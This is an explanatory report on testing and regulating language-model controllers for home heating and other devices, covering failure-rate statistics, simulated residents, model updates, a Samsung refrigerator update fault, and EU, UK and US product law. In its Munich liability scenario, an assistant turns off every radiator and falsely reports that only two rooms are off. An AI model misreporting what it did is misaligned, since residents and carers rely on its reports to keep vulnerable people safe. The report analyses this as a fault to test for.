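| Severity | Example | Tolerable in one home | Per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A lamp stays off | Once a month | 1 in 600 |
| Moderate | The heating runs all night in an empty room | Once a year | 1 in 7,300 |
| Severe | The front door unlocks at night | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 7.3 million |

Even a rate of one unlocked door per home every 1,000 years would mean 1,000 unlocked doors a year in a million homes, so a manufacturer might well want a stricter limit.

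### Building the test set

Each test case needs a starting state for the home, a request, the correct final state and a list of things that must not change. In SimuHome, Seo and colleagues use a good method for creating starting states. They begin with every device off, run several rounds of random but permitted commands, and let simulated time pass so that the rooms warm or cool. Testers can reuse the random seed to recreate the same home and test two versions of a controller under identical conditions.

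The requests should then vary in at least seven ways:

| Variation | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased command | "Warm up Zoe's room" instead of "heat the spare room" | The same setting |
| Repeated command | The same request ten times from the same state | The same setting each time |
| Infeasible request | "Make it warmer" when the heat pump is already at full power | An explanation, and no other change |
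| Missing device | "Turn on the humidifier" in a room without one | An explanation, and no other change |
| Lost connection | The thermostat stops answering after a command | A warning that the thermostat has not confirmed |
| Sensor error | The bedroom sensor reports exactly 19 °C for ten hours | An alarm, with the frost limit still working |
| Several residents | John asks for 22 °C a minute after Janet asked for 18 °C | Whatever policy the household has chosen |

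To measure how well an agent copes with variation, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* runs a set of tasks normally and again with rephrased instructions, failing tools or changed data formats. The score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The changes include date formats, which matter for a family calendar because 11/12/2026 means 11 December in Britain and 12 November in the United States.

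The ratio of accuracy on rephrased commands to accuracy on the original wording can be 1 even when rephrasing makes some commands fail. Suppose a controller gets 80 out of 100 commands right in their original wording and 80 right when they are rephrased. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, 40 of the commands work in one wording and fail in the other. Testers should therefore compare the results command by command.

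Tests need two scores for how a controller asks the user questions. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) measures how often an agent completes a task without asking needlessly and, separately, how often it stops to ask when information is missing. A controller that asked about everything would get a perfect score on the second measure but a very low one on the first.

Some test cases should stay hidden from the developers. Otherwise they will adjust the prompt until the controller passes those cases, and the score will be a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

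### Language models in the role of residents

Residents also open windows, switch off heaters and go out while the controller is in the middle of a task, and testing it on a list of separate requests doesn't cover this. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) had language models play the resident in a simulated home.

The simulated home was one room with a heater, an air conditioner, a humidifier, a vent, a window, a television and a coffee machine. The devices followed fixed rules, and the outdoor weather came from records for Natick, Massachusetts, between 2018 and 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, software gave a language model the time, the temperature and humidity, the state of each device, and whether the resident was at home, asleep or away. The software asked the model how it would set each device to make the room comfortable, then extracted the settings from the reply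 and applied them.

A checker tested ten requirements once every simulated minute. For example, the heater and air conditioner must never run together, and the window must be closed when nobody is home. The result for each requirement was the share of checks that it failed.

The home rarely broke any of its ten requirements when the tests had no simulated resident, and it never broke six of them. Adding a resident made it break all ten more often. The most frequent failures were temperatures or humidity outside the permitted range and a window open in an empty home. Failures were more common in cold weather when there was no resident, but with one they were more common in the hot months, with another peak in January. A controller that passes its tests in June may therefore still fail in winter.

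The study didn't compare these residents with real ones, so nobody knows how closely they resemble them. The models were Vicuna and Llama 2, both from 2023, and some of their apparently human unpredictability may have been error. The prompt used 1 to mean "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window, which a small model could easily mix up. The larger version of Vicuna caused more failures than the smaller one. Li, Ban and colleagues suggest that its behaviour was more complex and nuanced, but it may instead have been less realistic.

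The ten requirements also don't match harm exactly. A resident who turns off the heater in a room at 15 °C breaks one of them but may prefer a cool room. The upper temperature limit was 32 °C, so a baby's room at 30 °C would pass even though that heat could be unsafe for the baby.

The same method could test a model controller if the simulated resident's remarks went to the controller as requests. The resident and the controller should run on different models, since a model may phrase requests in just the ways it interprets well. Simulated residents are a good source of awkward sequences that no tester would have written, and a person can judge whether each failure matters. Simulation can't show how often such sequences occur in real homes.

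### From simulation to real homes

Testing starts in simulation because mistakes there are harmless and time can run faster. The controller is then installed in real homes, where the existing thermostat or rules keep running the home. The new controller receives the same requests and sensor readings but only records what it would have done.

If 200 homes each produce 20 commands a day, this stage generates 120,000 proposals in 30 days, far too many to read. Code can pick out the ones that involve a listed hazard or differ from what happened, and a person can decide whether each is a mistake. This stage exposes the controller to real accents, untidy calendars and bad sensors. It doesn't show the effects of a proposal, because nobody carries it out. If the controller would have started heating at four, the record shows only that the room stayed cold. The controller also bases every later proposal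 on a home that something else is running.

If the finished product will ask people to approve its actions, the approvals need testing too. Hsu and colleagues would treat a claim of human approval as false if the logs showed that people accept proposals reflexively. With volunteers' prior consent, a tester could occasionally show them a wrong proposal and count how many of these they approve.

The last stage before general sale is a limited release, in which the controller controls devices in a small number of homes, at first without access to locks or heaters. A larger release is more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one home in 1,000, a release to 100 homes has about a 10% chance of including an affected home. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 homes.

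The release also has to last long enough for slow faults to appear. The Nest bug of January 2016 took about two weeks to appear, so a three-day trial would have missed it. The developer should write down beforehand what would stop the release, such as any severe incident or a second false report that the heating is on. Volunteers tend to be patient enthusiasts who own a spare heater, so success in their homes is weak evidence about how the controller would perform in a home with a newborn baby.

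### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose a controller completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is just under 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is

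1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The tester would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the tester must start counting again from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

Research benchmarks are much too small to support claims like this. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* drew 250 scenarios at random from 4,000, so its scores have a margin of error of up to 6.2 percentage points. SimuHome has 50 cases of each kind, so a controller that passes every case of one kind could still have a failure rate of nearly 6% on that kind.

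A failure rate of 0.1% would meet the minor limit in the severity table but not the moderate one. Showing that a controller meets the moderate limit would take about 22,000 trials without a failure, and the severe limit would take about 22 million. A large company could run that many in simulation, but the simulated homes would have to be accurate about events that happen once in several million commands, and nobody has a simulator like that. The evidence that a controller meets the severe limit therefore has to come mainly from fixed code. If the model has no unlock function, testers can check very thoroughly whether the few lines of code that should refuse the command do so.

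### Trials that don't resemble the household's requests

The 0.1% limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose all 3,000 trials were simple commands to lights and plugs, but in real homes 5% of requests schedule something for later, and the controller fails one in ten of those. Even if it never fails on anything else, its real failure rate is

0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

This is five times the limit the tester announced. More trials of the same kind would lower the announced limit without making it more accurate.

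The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 300 commands repeated ten times each, the repeats reveal random variation but contain no new wording. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of trials to an effective number. For *N* trials with *m* repeats of each command, this is approximately

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between repeats of the same command. It is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as about 545, and the upper limit rises to 0.55%. With a correlation of 1 they count as 300, and the limit is 1%. Running every trial in the same simulated home causes the same problem, since one unusual thermostat could affect them all.

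A tester can get a realistic mix of requests by sampling at random from the logs of households that have agreed to it. The proposal stage is a good source of these logs. Rare but dangerous requests need a separate test with its own result, because a random sample of 3,000 requests might contain only two or three of them.

### When the provider changes the model

If the provider replaces the model, the 3,000 successes no longer support any claim about the product, because the new model may interpret some requests differently.

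An update can break commands that used to work without changing the average score. For example, an old and a new model might both get 950 out of 1,000 test commands right, even though 30 commands that used to work now fail and 30 that used to fail now work. A household that relies on one of the newly failing commands will find the assistant worse. After an update, testers should identify the commands whose results changed and run each of them several times to tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs.

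Testers also need an exact record of what they tested. Hsu and colleagues tie their evidence to a particular installation, which they identify by the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the access permissions, the hosting service, the person responsible and the date. For a home, the record should also include the speech recogniser, the gatekeeper's limits and the software version of each device.

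Their draft distinguishes changes that invalidate the earlier evidence, changes that require a partial retest and changes that require no retest. In a home, a new model would invalidate the evidence about how the controller interprets requests. A new thermostat would require tests of the heating and of any request that might now reach the wrong device, while a new colour for the app's icon would require no tests.

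Developers can gain time for these tests by pinning the model version, which means requesting one exact version so that the provider can't substitute another under the same name. Providers retire old versions, so the developer has to test a replacement before that happens. Pinning doesn't stop other parts of the system from changing, including calendar services and device software. A household can pin a model that runs on its own computer, but only the company can control the version used in Gemini for Home or Alexa+.

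A short daily test can catch unannounced changes. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, a test of 50 commands has a 99.5% chance of including at least one failure. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is about 39%, so the daily test can't replace the full one.

Rollback means returning to the last approved version. The developer has to keep that version's prompt, tools and limits as well as the model, and should practise the switch before it is needed. Rollback doesn't undo changes the faulty version made. If that version wrote a heating rule with the wrong hours, the rule will keep running after the rollback. The log should therefore record which version created each rule, so that code can suspend the suspect ones and prompt the household to check them.

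For each command, a useful log records the transcribed speech, the information in the prompt, the model version, the tool calls, the gatekeeper's decision, the device's state afterwards and the spoken reply. It should also record whether somebody reversed the action within a few minutes, which is often the only sign of a mistake. The log reveals when people sleep and when the house is empty, so it should stay in the home where possible, and the controller should delete old entries.

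After a serious failure, reviewers use the log to find the step that went wrong and check whether other homes have the same fault. They then add the case to the test set, so that every later version has to pass it. Near misses deserve the same treatment. If the gatekeeper blocks an attempt to set a nursery to 35 °C, nobody is hurt, but the model has still made a dangerous mistake. (Some incidents also have to go to a regulator.)

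### The Samsung refrigerators

In September 2026, a software update stopped some Samsung refrigerators in South Korea from cooling, just before the Chuseok holiday, when families store a lot of food. Samsung said it had sent the software to some customers by mistake during testing on the afternoon of 22 September (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "냉장고 SW 오배포 즉각 중단…추석 고객 불편 최소화"*). Owners said restarting the refrigerators or resetting the circuit breaker didn't help, and some moved thawing food elsewhere.

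진 (2026) gives the fullest account of why the Samsung refrigerators failed, reporting in *삼성전자, 냉장고 '먹통 사태'에 스마트싱스 업데이트 즉각 중단* that a system error released software still in internal testing. One owner came home to a refrigerator that had stopped working, removed it from Samsung's SmartThings app and could not add it again. Owners lost the interior light and touch controls as well as the cooling, according to TechRadar's *'I'll have to throw away all the holiday food I bought'*.

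Once Samsung noticed the error, it stopped distributing the update and sent out engineers, aiming to finish repairs by 24 September. *추석인데 삼성전자 냉장고, SW 업데이트 이후 '먹통'…“무상 수리 제공”* (이, 2026) reports that the repairs were free and that the company planned to contact affected owners who had not yet reported a fault. Samsung was still considering whether to pay for spoiled food. *Samsung's AI Refrigerators Have A Big Problem* (Stinson, 2026) quotes an owner who asked what to do in the meantime if the repair couldn't happen until October. None of these reports gives the number of refrigerators affected.

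Samsung sells these as AI refrigerators, but nothing in the reports suggests that a language model was at fault. Better tests might not have helped, because the software went out before the company had finished testing it. The failure was in the system that decides which software reaches customers. One safeguard is to make appliances in homes accept only software with a digital signature reserved for approved releases, so that they reject a test version even if someone sends it.

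Stopping the distribution protected the homes that had not yet received the update. Engineers apparently had to visit the others, so a rollback that depends on a working appliance is not enough. A refrigerator or thermostat can keep its previous software in a separate part of its memory and return to it automatically if the new version fails to start properly. Running the cooling or the frost limit on a separate chip that updates to the screen and app can't change is safer still. It is unclear from the reports whether Samsung's refrigerators had either protection.

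### How much less work fixed rules need

A heating rule that depends on four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is a weekday and whether anybody is home, has 16 combinations to test. Twenty such rules have 320 combinations, plus 190 pairs of rules to check for conflicts. Testers should also vary the order in which the facts change, since the rule that left a family in a cold room failed only when the temperature fell before they came home. A laptop can still run all these tests quickly, and each test needs only one run because the rules always send the same command in the same situation.

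Testing a model controller on 300 requests, each from ten starting states and with five repeats per state, takes 15,000 runs. At 20 seconds a run, that is about 83 hours of computing, though many runs can take place at once. Paying people to decide the correct result for each request and review doubtful cases is probably the larger expense. Much of their work can be reused, but every new model requires a new set of runs.

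This comparison makes rules look slightly better than they are. Testing a rule can't show whether its author chose the right behaviour, and the software that runs the rules also needs a staged release and a rollback. Rule-based systems also don't handle most of the requests that make a model laborious to test.

A controller that combines rules with a language model needs less testing than one that sends everything to the model. If the gatekeeper allows the dining room anything from 15 to 24 °C in half-degree steps, testers can try all 19 permitted settings and thousands of forbidden ones. Those results remain valid when the provider changes the model, as long as the gatekeeper hasn't changed.

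## Safety standards, product law and liability for home controllers

Whether a manufacturer must run such tests, or show anyone the results, depends on which part of the system could cause the harm. For example, a heating system might combine a gas boiler, a wireless thermostat and a cloud voice assistant that uses another company's language model. Existing rules cover the boiler's flame in great detail and the thermostat's passwords in some detail, but very few require evidence that the assistant sets the right room to the right temperature.

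### IEC 60730 and the thermostat's own software

IEC 60730 is the international standard for automatic electrical controls, such as thermostats, timers and burner controls, in household equipment. The current edition, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), covers a control's operating values, times and sequences only where they affect the safety of the equipment.

Annex H of the standard sorts control software into three classes. The definitions below follow Microchip's *Software Classes*, a guide for engineers who use the company's chips.

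| Class | What the software does | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody relies on it for the equipment's safety | Room thermostat |
| B | It prevents a hazard if something else in the appliance fails | Cut-out on an electric heater |
| C | It prevents a hazard with no other protective device behind it | Gas burner control |

Class B and C software must detect faults in its own processor, memory and clock and bring the appliance to a safe state. Intertek (2026), a testing company, describes how a laboratory checks this. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, then deliberately cause some of those failures to check the list. They expose the control to electromagnetic interference and confirm that its safety functions still work. They also review the developers' process for writing, testing and changing the software.

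A language model that picks heating targets would normally be in Class A, provided that separate controls handle the flame and any overheating. The standard then sets almost no requirements for the model's decisions. For example, a thermostat works correctly under the standard if it holds a convalescent's bedroom at exactly 12 °C because the model set that target.

The standard is more useful for the fixed code around the model. A manufacturer could build the frost limit as a Class B function and have a laboratory test it with a broken sensor or corrupted memory. Putting the model itself in Class B or C would be very hard, because reviewers would have to examine its development and control every change to it, and it may belong to another company that replaces it twice a year.

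### What Matter certification tests

The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, certifies products that follow the standard. A manufacturer declares which clusters and optional features its device supports, and an authorised laboratory runs scripted tests of each. For a thermostat, a script might write a new heating target, read it back, then send a target outside the permitted range to check that the thermostat returns an error. Certified devices carry a digital certificate that a controller can verify when the device joins the home.

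Device certification makes some of the safeguards described earlier more dependable. Reading back a setting works only if the thermostat reports it accurately, and a gatekeeper's temperature limits are stronger if the thermostat also enforces its own. A controller can be certified too, which shows that it can connect devices and send well-formed commands. But certification can't show that the assistant picked the right temperature, because a command to set 17 °C is as valid in Matter as one to set 21 °C.

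### Security rules

ETSI EN 303 645 is a European standard for the security of connected consumer products. It bans default passwords that are the same on every device and requires manufacturers to give researchers a way to report weaknesses. Two other provisions help with heating. Devices should keep working locally when the network fails, and their software must validate incoming data. This validation rejects malformed data, but it would not block a well-formed command to turn the heating off.

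The UK made three of the standard's requirements compulsory on 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessed default passwords, must publish a contact for security reports, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These requirements do not cover whether an assistant carries out commands correctly, so one that confuses two rooms could still comply.

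The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes much further, but its subject is still cybersecurity. It requires companies to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, this duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

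Most connected products, such as coffee machines, are in a default category, and their manufacturers certify their own compliance, according to the law firm CMS. Stricter rules apply to the Act's list of "important" products, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces. The list includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, as well as smart locks, security cameras and baby monitors. Manufacturers of these products must involve an outside body in the assessment unless they follow recognised European standards.

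From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will subject home assistants to more scrutiny than coffee machines, but only for security. The Act applies if an intruder turns off the heating through a weakness in the software, but not if the assistant does the same because it misunderstood a sentence.

### General product safety law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, comes closer to covering the assistant's decisions. Manufacturers may sell only safe products, and must analyse the risks and keep the analysis on file. They must consider the people most at risk, including children and older people, and the effect of other products the item may connect to. Where relevant, they must also consider a product's learning and predictive functions. They must report any death or serious injury a product causes.

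This regulation seems meant for products such as an assistant that might leave a frail person in the cold, but it sets no test method or maximum failure rate. One manufacturer could run 22,000 trials and another could write two pages of assurances, and an inspector would have no agreed measure for comparing them. More specific EU safety law takes precedence where it covers the same risk, as it does for gas appliances and radio equipment. The regulation applies to "items", a word that covers a smart speaker more clearly than software that runs entirely in the cloud. The UK has a similar general duty in regulations from 2005.

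In the United States, most household products need no government approval before sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a company must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall.

Recalls can address faults in how a product responds to input, as well as faults in its hardware. In May 2014 the commission announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest Protect smoke alarms. People could silence the alarm by waving, but Nest had found that other movement nearby could also activate this feature and delay the alarm in a real fire. The remedy was an automatic software update that disabled the feature. The alarm did not use a language model, but an assistant that mistook one request for another could present the same kind of hazard. The law applied only after the alarms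 were in people's homes, and it relied on the company to discover and report the fault.

The Federal Communications Commission created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected products, in 2024. UL Solutions, the programme's lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the label. The label's criteria cover passwords, updates and data protection, so even a successful programme would not have assessed whether a controller operates a home safely.

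### When the AI Act treats a home controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that are missing elsewhere, but they apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and few home controllers will be in that category. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system in a consumer product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require a third party to assess the product. The safety laws include those on gas appliances and radio equipment, but not the Low Voltage Directive, which covers ordinary electrical safety. A plain electric radiator with a wired connection is therefore outside this part of the Act, no matter how an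 AI controls it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Convenience and energy saving do not count as safety purposes, but the failure test remains, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition just by describing its product as a convenience.

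The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, use heating as an example. An AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only plans heating schedules is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is discomfort or a higher bill. The table applies the two conditions to four cases.

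| System | Safety component | Outside assessment | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that tunes a gas flame and could cause carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant that sends targets to a boiler with its own burner control and cut-out | Usually not | Yes, for the boiler | Usually not |
| AI that plans heating for comfort and savings | No | Irrelevant | No |
| Thermostat AI whose failure could endanger a frail resident | Yes | Disputable | Unclear |

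The second row shows that a product's legal status can depend on how its work is divided between the model and fixed code. The draft treats a remote service like any other component, so running the model in the cloud makes no difference. The status depends on how much harm the model can do. If fixed code keeps the flame safe whatever the model sends, the model can make a room too hot or too cold but can't fill it with carbon monoxide.

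The last row matters most for a convalescent. The Commission expects most AI in smart thermostats not to be a safety component, but a footnote lists thermostats and smart door locks as possible exceptions, depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly by children and vulnerable people. A company that advertises its controller for the homes of elderly parents would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a frail user.

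Even then, the thermostat has to meet the second condition. Under the EU's radio equipment law, a manufacturer can assess the safety of its own wireless thermostat without following any standard, which suggests that the condition isn't met. For some other requirements, the manufacturer can self-assess only if it applies official European standards, and the draft guidelines treat this conditional self-assessment as equivalent to an outside check. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether a connected thermostat meets the condition. Even the final guidelines will not settle the matter, because they are not binding (European Commission, 2026) and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

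A separate part of the Act covers safety components used in supplying gas, heating or electricity, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. That would include some systems that run a district heating network, but presumably not a thermostat in one house.

The July amendment also postponed the duties because of a shortage of standards. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products, and from 2 December 2027 to the separate list that includes energy supply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. Manufacturers therefore have no official European method yet for measuring the accuracy of a high-risk heating controller.

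Products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change. The earlier tests suggest that it should, since a new model can fail on requests that the old one handled, but a company that replaces its model twice a year would strongly prefer that it didn't.

### The new liability rules

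Liability law applies after somebody has been hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it now covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

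Not every country will have adopted the directive in time. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on the draft law ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Someone injured there in January may have to rely on the older law, because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has adopted it.

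*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes the main changes. A manufacturer is responsible for defects that arise while the product is still under its control, including those caused by a faulty or missing update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They may also presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm, or if a defect is likely but the case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

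Those presumptions matter a great deal for language models because an injured person has no access to the prompt or the tool calls, and may be unable to reproduce the failure if the same request works the next day.

### A heating cut that injures a resident

Suppose William and Jenny live in Munich and buy the heating system described above, new, in January 2027. Their elderly relative is recovering upstairs from an operation. One cold night Jenny asks the assistant to turn off the heating in the two reception rooms. It turns off every radiator in the house and tells her that the heating in those rooms is off. By morning the relative's bedroom is at 11 °C, and he goes to hospital with hypothermia.

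His claim would most naturally be against the assistant's provider. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault. The assistant did something plainly different from what Jenny asked, which looks like an obvious malfunction. The directive doesn't let the provider exclude this liability in its terms of service. A mistake by another company in the chain doesn't reduce what the provider owes him either.

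The thermostat's maker will say that its product obeyed a valid command, which is a good defence but perhaps not a complete one. The maker knew that assistants would control its thermostats, and the relative could argue that people are entitled to expect a minimum temperature that no assistant can override. If the thermostat had shut down because of its own faulty update, as the Nest thermostats did in 2016, the maker would be the main target of the claim and the assistant might not matter.

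The model's provider would be harder to hold liable. The directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and a model built into an assistant could be such a component. But the relative would have to show that the model itself was defective. Its provider supplies the same model for thousands of purposes, and can argue that every language model makes mistakes and that the assistant's designers should have checked the model's commands. The distinction between manufacturer and provider hardly matters for Gemini for Home, because Google provides both the assistant and the model.

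Jenny isn't a manufacturer, so the directive doesn't apply to her, but ordinary negligence law does. She probably did nothing wrong by believing the assistant. If it had warned her that the whole house was off and she had ignored the warning, she could have been negligent. If she had been injured herself, any carelessness on her part could have reduced her compensation.

The outcome depends heavily on what the records show:

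| What the records show | Most exposed | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny named two rooms and the assistant turned off all of them | Assistant provider | Little, if the log has survived |
| The command was right, but an update stopped the thermostat | Thermostat maker | That the update caused the failure |
| The errors began when the model was replaced | Assistant provider, perhaps the model provider too | That the model itself was defective |
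| Jenny said "turn the heating off" and forgot her relative | Jenny, perhaps the assistant provider | That users could expect a warning |

In the last case, a court would have to consider the assistant's judgement. The assistant followed its instructions, so nothing malfunctioned in the obvious sense. The relative would have to argue that a product with access to a calendar showing his stay should have asked before turning off the heat in January. Courts have not settled this question. His argument would be easier to make if the provider had advertised how well its assistant understands the household.

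The provider might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. Freeman and colleagues list Germany among the countries that keep this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The defence looks weak for a language model, because published tests have shown for years that these controllers sometimes act on the wrong devices.

The relative could recover the cost of his injury, and if the pipes had burst, the couple could have claimed for private property damaged by the water. As Januschewsky notes, the old €500 threshold for property damage is disappearing. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so nobody could use it to claim for a night of wasted gas.

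A household that had built the same controller itself would be in a weaker position. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who wrote a faulty integration would not be liable under it. The relative might have a claim against a company that sold one of the parts, or against whoever in the family put them together.

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without fault, but it was written for physical goods, and whether it covers standalone software is uncertain. The Law Commission took on a review of product liability in 2025. In the United States, liability would depend on the state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

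The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a company was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Some lawmakers now want it back. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility between the companies involved. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the Parliament's centrist groups are split on the issue, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The withdrawal probably matters little for the relative in Munich, since his strongest claim doesn't require anyone to have been at fault. It would matter more for financial losses and for claims against companies that aren't manufacturers.

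### The missing evidence

For most home controllers, no rule requires the manufacturer to measure how often the assistant does the wrong thing and keep that rate below a limit before sale. The engineering standards cover whether devices obey commands, and the security rules cover protection against commands from strangers. General safety law covers wrong decisions in principle but lets the manufacturer choose the evidence. The AI Act would require more, but only for high-risk systems and only from 2028.

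Liability gives companies more reason to test voluntarily for faults that could burst a pipe than for faults that could leave a home cold overnight. Most temperature errors injure nobody, and few people will sue over being cold. When someone is injured, it can be hard to prove that the assistant was the cause if the boiler was old, a window was open and the resident was frail.

### What a certificate could require

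A certificate for model controllers could fill much of this gap without a new law, at least at first. An independent laboratory would test a named version of the product, including its model, prompt, tools and limits. The evidence required for certification should depend on which devices the controller can reach.

| Grade | Devices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Lamps, music, blinds | The manufacturer's own test results, in a standard format |
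| Heating | Thermostats, heaters, heat pumps | Laboratory tests of the fixed limits and of the model's commands |
| Restricted | Locks, ovens, gas appliances | Proof that fixed code blocks every dangerous command |

For the heating grade, the laboratory would first check that the fixed code keeps to the frost limit and the minimum bedroom temperature despite lost connections, broken sensors and hostile commands. It could take most of these tests from IEC 60730.

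The laboratory would then test the model on several thousand requests that the manufacturer had never seen, in simulated homes of different sizes. The certificate should give separate rates for wrong rooms, wrong temperatures and false success reports. For vague requests such as "make it cosy", the laboratory could check only that the controller stayed within the household's limits and asked the user when a mistake could have serious consequences.

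A limit of one failure in 1,000 across all commands would be pointless for now, because the best models in the published tests fail on several in every hundred. The limit should apply to harmful errors that get past the fixed code. To show that these occur on fewer than one request in 1,000, a laboratory would need to run about 3,000 varied requests without a harmful error getting through, which is practical.

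The certificate would also need rules for after the sale. The manufacturer would have to keep a log in the home, report serious incidents, and repeat the tests whenever it replaced the language model, or the certificate would lapse.

The main argument for such a scheme is that buyers can't gather this evidence themselves. A company with a careful controller also can't prove it to customers, who see the same advertisements for every product. If regulators later made part of the scheme compulsory, it would help injured people too, because the Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm.

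### Cost, slower updates and false reassurance

The most familiar objection to certification is its cost. Suppose a certificate costs €50,000. A company that sells a million controllers pays five cents for each, while one that sells 2,000 pays €25. The scheme could drive out small manufacturers and leave the market to Amazon and Google. A public test set, free simulation software and a low price for the basic grade would help. Volunteer projects such as those on Home Assistant could not reasonably be expected to pay, so a compulsory scheme would have to exempt them or certify only the fixed limits in the devices they control.

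The delay from laboratory testing could do more harm than its cost. Google updates Gemini for Home every couple of weeks, so a laboratory that took a month to test each update could not keep up. If an update would cut failures from 2% of commands to 1%, and a million homes each give 20 commands a day, each day of delay would result in 200,000 failures that the update would have prevented, or 5.6 million over four weeks.

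That calculation assumes the update is an improvement, which the manufacturer knows only if it has tested the update. A sensible compromise is for the manufacturer to run the standard tests itself before each release, while the laboratory audits a sample of the results and repeats the full set once or twice a year. Urgent fixes could be released first and tested within days. Updates wouldn't affect the certificate for the frost limit, provided the limit runs on separate code.

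False reassurance is harder to fix. A controller that only just meets the limit of one harmful error in 1,000 requests, and handles two heating requests a day, has about an even chance of making at least one such error in a year. Many buyers would understand "certified for heating" to mean that this can't happen, and might stop checking the bedroom of someone who can't get up to turn the dial. The home could then be less safe than if the controller had no certificate.

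A label that clearly stated the measured error rate, the date and the version would help a little, though few people read labels closely. It would be more effective to refuse the heating grade to any controller whose safety depends on the model being right. The bedroom of the relative in Munich would then have stayed above 16 °C whatever the assistant did, and the assistant's errors would only have annoyed the family.
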